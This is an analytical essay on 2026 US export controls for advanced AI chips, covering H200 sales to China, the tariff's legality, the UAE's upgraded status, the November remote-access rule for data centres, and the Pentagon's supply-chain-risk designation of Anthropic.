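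Chinese buyers must screen their own customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The application must name any remote users based in, or with a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. BIS can check these names against its records, but the requirement gives it little power to find out what happens later inside a Chinese data centre, which American officials can visit only with Beijing's cooperation.

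Finally, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each batch in the United States, so that officials can check whether the chips match the licence application. The condition also requires Nvidia to bring its H200s into the country, where the government can tax them. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they would otherwise have no reason to enter the United States on their way to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that BIS kept the presumption of denial for the same chips when an exporter ships them from abroad.

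Trump imposed that tax, a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips, the day before the BIS rule took effect. JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists one qualifying range as a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, which includes the H200. The tariff applies only to chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). Imports for American data centres are exempt, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Additional Tariff Imposed on Imports of Some Semiconductors* explains.

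Licensing depended largely on officials' discretion, because they could refuse an exporter that met every condition. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In public, he said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

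### Is payment for permission lawful?

The 15 per cent share had a weak legal basis because statute bans licence fees and the Constitution bans export taxes. A payment that officials demand in return for a licence is hard to distinguish from a fee. The Supreme Court applied the export tax ban in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), striking down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo and did not reflect the cost of the services provided. A share of revenue is likewise tied to the value of sales, not to the cost of a service.

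The administration could answer that the payment was a voluntary contract, although Nvidia could not sell without the government's agreement. It could also argue that the constitutional ban did not apply because an H20 shipped from Taiwan to China never left an American state. The second argument seems stronger to me, but it does not address the statutory ban on fees.

Under the H200 arrangement, the government collects the money through a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows it to tax. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) explains that the authority comes from section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president adjust duties on imports that threaten national security. The revenue share had no such statutory basis.

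The tariff still works much like a tax on exports. Chips imported for American data centres are exempt, while the same chips imported for re-export are taxed at 25 per cent. Importers who re-export goods can normally claim back most of the duty, but no such refund is available here, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026). A challenger could cite *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), in which the Supreme Court struck down a stamp tax on shipping documents because it was in effect a tax on the exports. The government could reply that the tariff is due when the chips arrive, whatever happens to them afterwards. It would have more trouble explaining why importing the chips threatens national security only when they will be re-exported.

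A court may never decide the question. Nvidia pays the duty and would be the obvious plaintiff, but if it won, the administration could stop granting licences.

### Beijing closes the market

The Chinese government began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip soon after Washington promised to license its export. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no "backdoors" that would allow hidden access or control.

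The regulator published no proof of a backdoor and had an industrial reason to make the accusation, but its worry about tracking had some basis. According to Reuters, Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country a chip was operating in. This feature reassures Congress about smuggling but gives Beijing another reason to distrust the product. Nvidia offers the software to customers as an option and opposes American bills that would make it compulsory.

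In August 2025 Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, the chip with slower memory. That month the competition authority also announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with an earlier acquisition. The government gave guidance to individual companies rather than publishing an import ban, which let it reduce purchases quietly and make exceptions.

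It treated the H200 the same way. When BIS announced the easier review in January 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By July, American licences were available to a growing number of buyers, but Kessler told Congress that month that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

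In August 2026 Beijing approved the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes an import system that closely resembles the American export system, with officials deciding each case separately. Each company's American licence is understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland.

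That condition left very few places to put the chips. In its January rule BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, so a licensed H200 could not simply go to a Tencent data centre in Singapore. Hong Kong was the main exception, because American export rules have treated it as part of China since 2020, while China still runs a customs border between it and the mainland. About 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

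Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter to 25 October 2026, about 2 per cent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion. Some outlets wrongly described the whole sum as H200 revenue, but the Hopper generation also includes the H20. The tariff on these sales raised at most about $600 million, assuming that every chip was an H200 and that customs valued it at its selling price.

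The sales figure is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Even at $20,000 each, a low price for an H200, they would have brought in $12 billion. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that Nvidia sold most of them before July. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales by 25 October, or the reported number of chips is too high.

### Do the sales help or hinder Chinese chipmakers?

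Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps its developers tied to Nvidia's CUDA platform, because their programs and skills depend on it. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, he says, they will learn to use Huawei's, giving Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve its products and eventually sell them abroad. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" because they gave Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he was still making the same case in December 2026.

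Critics of the sales think Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. China has plenty of engineers, data and electricity, but it cannot make enough advanced chips, so every imported H200 lets its developers train or run models they otherwise could not. Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. The critics include leading members of both parties. According to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of chips going to China that the "door must be slammed shut", and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk. Huang and Amodei both have a commercial interest in the issue, since Nvidia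 sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

Some evidence supports the military part of the critics' case. CNBC reported that a Chinese satellite company, Chang Guang, had used 16 A800s to train a model for analysing images, and linked the company's technology to Iranian surveillance of American bases. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* adds Nvidia's reply that it had sold no A800s since 2023 and that its shipments to Chinese customers had complied with the rules. Nobody has established when Chang Guang got the chips. If it bought them before October 2023, the purchase was probably legal. Sixteen chips are also far too few for a limit on total computing power to matter, so the example supports close checks on buyers more than a cap on volume.

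The main dispute is over how many chips China can make. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would produce at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C's TPP works out to 12,480, about four fifths of the H200's. If Huawei met its plan, those 910Cs would provide about half the computing power of the nearly 900,000 chips that the United States licensed in six months.

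This comparison is rough, because Huawei's target was only a plan, licensed chips are not necessarily delivered, and other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, also make AI chips. But other evidence suggests that Huawei had trouble producing enough. The analysis firm TechInsights took several 910Cs apart and found processor dies made by TSMC, which Huawei could no longer legally order, so some of the 910C supply relied on production outside China. The next model on Huawei's published schedule, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of 8,000, a third less than the 910C's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated in late 2025 that Huawei's total output of AI computing power was about 5 per cent of Nvidia's and would fall to around 2 per cent by 2027.

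Chinese customers' behaviour in 2026 was consistent with this scarcity. They rented many American chips abroad, and when the United States restricted remote access in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". In March, American prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. The Indian Express also describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China.

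Huang's argument about demand is stronger. Chinese cloud companies that once bought Nvidia chips by default now buy domestic ones, and James judged in August that it was "already too late for Nvidia" in China. American controls gave these companies a good reason to switch, because a supplier that may need a new licence every year is a risk even when its chips are better. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, and the Chinese government imposed the strictest restrictions on buying Nvidia's products after the US government had agreed to license them.

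The H200 was a fairly direct test of the idea that the United States can keep Chinese developers on American chips by selling to them. The idea failed because it also required the Chinese government's consent. Huang can reply that the earlier controls had led Beijing to avoid depending on Nvidia. That may be true, but a new licence can't reverse that. Beijing now seems to want both Chinese and American chips. It reserves most of the mainland market for domestic producers and lets its leading AI companies use American hardware elsewhere.

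I think the evidence favours the critics for the next few years. Imports hurt Huawei only if they take customers it could have supplied. As long as factories and memory limit its output, Huawei can sell everything it makes, and extra H200s mostly add to China's total computing power. Huang's argument would be stronger once Chinese factories could meet domestic demand, because each American sale would then replace a Chinese one. American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that point. His prediction that Huawei will use a protected home market to compete abroad covers a longer period, so current output figures do not refute it.

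### The halt, and Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of several extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, over suspected chip smuggling. US officials have accused Alice Huang of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, but have not concluded that she engaged in espionage (Business Today, *'Correct and proper decision'*). In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed that she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

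Five days after he left, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, and did not say whether the halt was permanent. On the same day, the company announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Nvidia had political reasons to stop, since BIS had issued its remote-access rule the day before and Congress was angry about smuggling. It also had a commercial reason, because China had largely refused to take delivery even before the halt, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The concession cost Nvidia little, since the sales were worth 2 per cent of revenue and customers could not collect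 the goods.

Kress also had the existing security and trade compliance teams report to the new committee as well as to her. Directors can now learn about export risks without relying on the chief executive, which seems useful given how closely Huang had identified himself with selling to China. But the committee can do little about chips that a customer resells through other companies, and Nvidia has not said that the committee can veto a sale.

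On 17 November Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board did not intend to bring Huang back. The board unanimously reinstated Huang on 23 November, after Trump publicly called for his return and Vice President JD Vance helped make the case to directors. Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do", as quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. He also said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31 per cent that day. Huang's good relations with Trump, which had helped Nvidia win the H200 licences, also helped him regain his job. But they gave Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, a reason to investigate both men.

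Huang testified privately to House committees on 1 December and publicly to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark quoted in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. He now told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them.

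In his written statement, Huang repeated that the world should build its AI on American technology, and that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He said that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. He did not mention resuming H200 sales. Trump told the *New York Times* on 3 December that he might reconsider his support after watching the full hearing, but said the next day that he had seen nothing in it that warranted Huang's departure. Congressional investigators are due to interview Lutnick, whose department approved the licences, on 17 December, according to AP's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*.

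## American chips in the Gulf and South-East Asia

Buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia want the same American chips as Chinese developers, and American officials have suspected companies in both regions of helping China get them. But the United States has treated the two regions differently. In July 2026 it let G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), import advanced chips without a licence. In November it began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres had been renting chips to Chinese companies.

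### G42's break with China

G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. In 2023 the company still used Huawei equipment, and its investment fund held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The BIS rule of October 2023 required a licence for advanced chips bound for the UAE, so G42's ties to China put its supply at risk. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 to the Entity List.

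G42 chose the American side. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In February 2024 its fund said it had sold its Chinese holdings. In April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The two companies also signed a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments had helped negotiate.

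The removal of Huawei equipment is easier to check than the sale of the holdings, because a partner's engineers can inspect a data centre. According to later press reports, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, took over the fund, so the separation may have been less complete than it looked.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set chip limits for almost every country. The rule had three tiers. Companies in the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Most countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Malaysia, India and Israel, were in the middle tier.

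Each country in the middle tier had a ceiling of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (about 1,700 H100s), did not need a licence and did not count towards the ceiling. Companies could exceed these limits by qualifying as trusted operators. An American cloud company with that status could build in most countries, but had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

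Under entry 4E091, the rule also controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone sending such weights to a data centre outside the allied group would have needed a licence. Open-weight models were exempt.

Nvidia and Oracle immediately opposed the rule because it limited sales in countries where they expected to grow. They argued that middle-tier buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, and Smith made the same argument for Microsoft. This was a weak argument at the time for the most powerful chips, because Huawei could not meet demand even in China. It was more convincing as an argument about trust, since a government planning a national data centre would not want to depend on a quota that Washington could cut. Anthropic supported the rule and asked for a smaller licence-free allowance.

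On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, uncertainty followed partly because the rule had also codified older BIS guidance, and it was now unclear whether that guidance was still valid. The rule stayed in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

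### The agreement of May 2025 and the chips licensed since

Two days after the announcement about the Diffusion Rule, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to present an AI partnership with the UAE. Its centrepiece was a data-centre campus with a planned power supply of five gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary version of the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

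The first large project on the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The project gives OpenAI capacity near customers in the Middle East and South Asia, and gives the UAE an American tenant with a strong interest in further export licences.

In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to match spending on its own data centres with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) describes BIS's chip approvals as subject to that commitment. The commitment avoids the ban on licence fees, but its security value is less obvious, since investment in American data centres does not prevent chips from being diverted in the UAE.

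Critics have also pointed to the Trump family's business interests. In May 2025 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, used $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Trump's family partly owns World Liberty. The New York Times examined the timing of this deal and the chip agreement, and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

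Licences arrived slowly, and American companies got them first. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that it had received permission in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Later in November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

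For G42, 35,000 chips is about a third of the 100,000 a year in the preliminary plan. It is still a great deal of computing power. Nvidia rates a GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, without the sparsity shortcut, which gives a TPP of 60,000. G42's licence therefore covered 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole UAE by the end of 2027 under the country ceiling. (TPP uses a chip's best number format, so the figure overstates the GB300's lead on work that needs longer numbers.)

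These figures are ceilings on purchases, except Microsoft's 21,500, which counts chips in place. Licence totals have matched deliveries even less closely since July 2026, because the main buyers in the UAE no longer need licences.

That month BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, its category for close allies. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, notes that no other Arab state has this status. BIS cited the countries' military partnership and the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion. It kept the licence requirement for AI chips, but exempted a list of approved buyers, set out in Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026):

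- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, for 270 days

All end users must also be on the list, so an approved company cannot freely import chips for unlisted users. MGX is not on the list, but its licence applications get favourable review. Other Emirati companies can apply for approval through a procedure that National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined.

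G42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To keep it, G42 and Core42 must either become "U.S. companies" or get BIS approval as foreign companies. G42 may therefore have to change its legal nationality three years after giving up Chinese suppliers. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status, and Humain still depends on licences.

### The American AI Exports Program

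The Diffusion Rule rationed American technology, but in July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote its export through the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health or farming, each designed for particular countries. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help.

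The idea resembles Huang's argument about CUDA, applied to governments. A ministry that buys its chips, cloud service and models together will find it hard to replace one part with a Chinese product later. The programme also offers chip companies state finance in markets where Chinese suppliers may have state finance of their own.

Participants must still comply with export controls, so a selected package can need a licence like any other sale. After November 2026, that could slow offers to the kind of country the programme was meant to attract. Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are large markets where Chinese technology companies already compete, and American suppliers now have to explain to customers there why BIS considers them a risk.

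### Renting chips in South-East Asia

A Chinese developer that cannot buy advanced chips can rent them abroad. For example, an operator in Malaysia buys servers with Nvidia chips and installs them in its data centre. The developer sends its code and training data over the network and pays for the hours it uses. When training ends, it downloads the weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, but the developer can run the model in China on whatever hardware is available.

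Renting chip capacity seemed legal until November 2026 because the controls applied to shipments of chips and not to rentals, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

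The Institute for Progress estimates that rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) takes these figures from Nikkei Asia. They are projections, and data centres do not publish their customer lists. Even so, a quarter would be too large a share for a government to ignore if it wants to limit China's total computing power.

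Megaspeed, the best-known company in this business, serves Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including in Malaysia, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that its former executive Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips but have not proved it. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has faced criticism because his department did not put the company on the Entity List.

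Press coverage of Megaspeed often conflates moving restricted chips into China without a licence, which was already illegal, with renting out chips in Malaysia to a Chinese customer, which was lawful on the common reading of the rules. The two are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Numerical patterns in some Chinese developers' models suggest that they were trained on Blackwell chips, but the patterns would be the same whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

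### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its two main parts are a licence requirement for shipments to five countries, aimed at chip smuggling, and a worldwide control on data centres, aimed at chip renting.

**From the chip to the service.** The new rule avoids declaring the service an export, which BIS had long advised it was not, and attaches the licence to the chip:

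1. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.
2. If a data centre starts supplying that much later, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" of the chips. The operator then needs a licence, although the chips have not moved from their racks.
3. A data centre that was already supplying that much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

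Lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that the Export Control Reform Act extends this far. BIS had itself supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests that officials thought they needed one. The lawyers also point out that the rule does not specify which existing prohibition a data centre would break by continuing without a licence after the 90 days. BIS may be able to put pressure on operators even without a good answer, because a data centre that loses access to the next generation of chips will lose its customers, and few operators would risk that to challenge the rule.

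**The threshold.** The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the advanced chips in question. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100s, which The Vanguard USA (2026) repeats, comes from rounding the chip's TPP to 16,000. The limit applies to the computing power that Chinese customers get, whatever the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 500 of them to Chinese companies supplies 7.9 million TPP and stays under the limit.

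| Computing power | Million TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 threshold | 12 | 758 |
| Diffusion Rule, licence-free orders per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,699 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 (2,048 H800s) | 32.4 | 2,048 |
| Diffusion Rule, country ceiling to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| G42's licence of November 2025 (35,000 GB300s) | 2,100 | 132,600 |

WilmerHale call the threshold notably low, since the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance was more than twice as high. The comparison is a little unfair, because that allowance limited what any middle-tier buyer could import, while the new threshold covers only what a data centre supplies to Chinese and other restricted customers. DeepSeek's cluster is a better guide. It was 2.7 times the threshold and would need a licence today, so the limit is low enough to cover the training of a competitive 2024 model. As chips improve, fewer are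 needed to reach the threshold, and 200 GB300s, which fill fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, are already enough.

A customer could try to rent 700 H100s from each of several data centres. BIS anticipated part of this by adding up the capacity of "linked data centres", separate sites that share work over a network as a single system. Unconnected suppliers still seem to be counted separately. Chips spread across them would be poorly suited to training one large model, because training needs fast connections, but they could answer users' questions well. The threshold, like TPP, therefore restricts training more than use.

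BIS applies another test to small data centres. It now says that the 2023 controls on chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters already covered any data centre where such a company has remote use of more than half of the total computing power. A centre with 600 H100s, all rented to Tencent, would therefore need a licence despite being under the new threshold. BIS advises violators to report themselves. National Law Review mocks the claim as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on BIS's published advice about computing services would have a reasonable defence, but it might still avoid a dispute because BIS also decides its future licence applications.

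The rule uses the same headquarters test as the 2023 controls, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The rule also covers indirect supply. Holland & Knight give the example of a non-Chinese customer that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

Chip sellers must therefore find out who owns or controls the clients of the data centres they supply. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, Holland & Knight and WilmerHale think BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a violation. National Law Review describes the refusal more mildly, as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. Under the stricter reading, an operator in Singapore that has promised its customers confidentiality may have to break that promise or go without chips.

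The exemption for commercial recommender systems applies only if the data centre's computing power is used for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. It excludes any system that generates new content. ByteDance could use rented chips to choose the next video on TikTok, but not to run a chatbot. An operator can hardly verify from the outside how a customer is using the chips, because the same chips can do both jobs and the customer may switch between them quickly.

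Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" and can add others. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further licence requirements.

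Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But the exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so Microsoft would need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to Tencent.

The rule also requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips fall under the AI controls unless the designer qualifies for a trusted status, and BIS now allows fewer ways to overcome that presumption. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for designers in Israel, an American ally, because they can no longer qualify by the normal route.

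Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Kessler had been urging his staff to approve H200 sales to China faster, so a rule that cut off Chinese renters did not fit BIS's recent approach. Companies that apply for licences will still deal with BIS, and case-by-case review gives officials who may not have wanted the rule considerable freedom in applying it.

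The effect on China will probably be smaller than IFP's estimate of a quarter of its computing power, because recommender systems, small rentals and licensed services can continue, and some operators may ignore the deadline. The rule could also make smuggling more attractive, since Chinese developers had less reason to buy black-market chips while renting was easy and apparently legal. The five-country licence requirement is supposed to make smuggling harder, but exporters get most of their information from the buyers.

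### Why the two regions got different terms

Officials attribute the difference to the risk of diversion. That can't be the whole reason, because a House committee chairman had wanted G42 on the Entity List only two and a half years before BIS exempted it. The UAE had changed its position since then, and it had more to offer than South-East Asian governments did. A single company with close ties to the ruling family could remove its Huawei equipment, accept inspections and bring in American partners, and the state could add investment and military cooperation. South-East Asia's data centres belong to many private owners, and Chinese customers are an important part of their business, so no government there could make the same offer on their behalf.

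Approval for licence-free imports into the UAE does not override BIS's rules on end use, and the data-centre control applies worldwide. G42 can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it until April 2027, but it needs a licence to rent more than 758 H100s' worth to Chinese companies. In both the Gulf and South-East Asia, companies can get chips most easily if they have an American owner, and lose them most easily if they have Chinese customers.

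South-East Asian governments had begun to respond before the November rule. Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025 over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, and Malaysia has required a permit to re-export American AI chips since July 2025. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Officials could compare the two figures, because an H100 draws up to 700 watts and an operator whose chips had left the country would use less power than its imports would require. The disclosures would not show who is using the chips remotely, which BIS now wants to know.

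## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

American ownership made AI chips easier to get in the Gulf and South-East Asia, but did not protect Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from exclusion at home. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A federal judge struck down one version of the designation in August, but an appeals court upheld the other in September. The Pentagon can therefore still bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it.

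### Two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target and fires without a human decision.

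The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the agreement broke down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, and asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule.

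Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each restriction. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate records about a person, and a model could combine such records for millions of people far more cheaply than human analysts could. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

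The Pentagon held that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. A commander who plans an operation around a tool has to know that it will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the department call them in real time when it wanted an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over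 lawful military uses.

Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could simply have bought from someone else. The lawsuits concerned the measures it took beyond that.

### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The judge later found the two threats inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other as essential. They are easier to reconcile if the danger is that an essential product might not work when needed.

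Amodei publicly rejected the terms on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, his statement barred a cloud provider with even one defence contract from hosting Claude for a bank.

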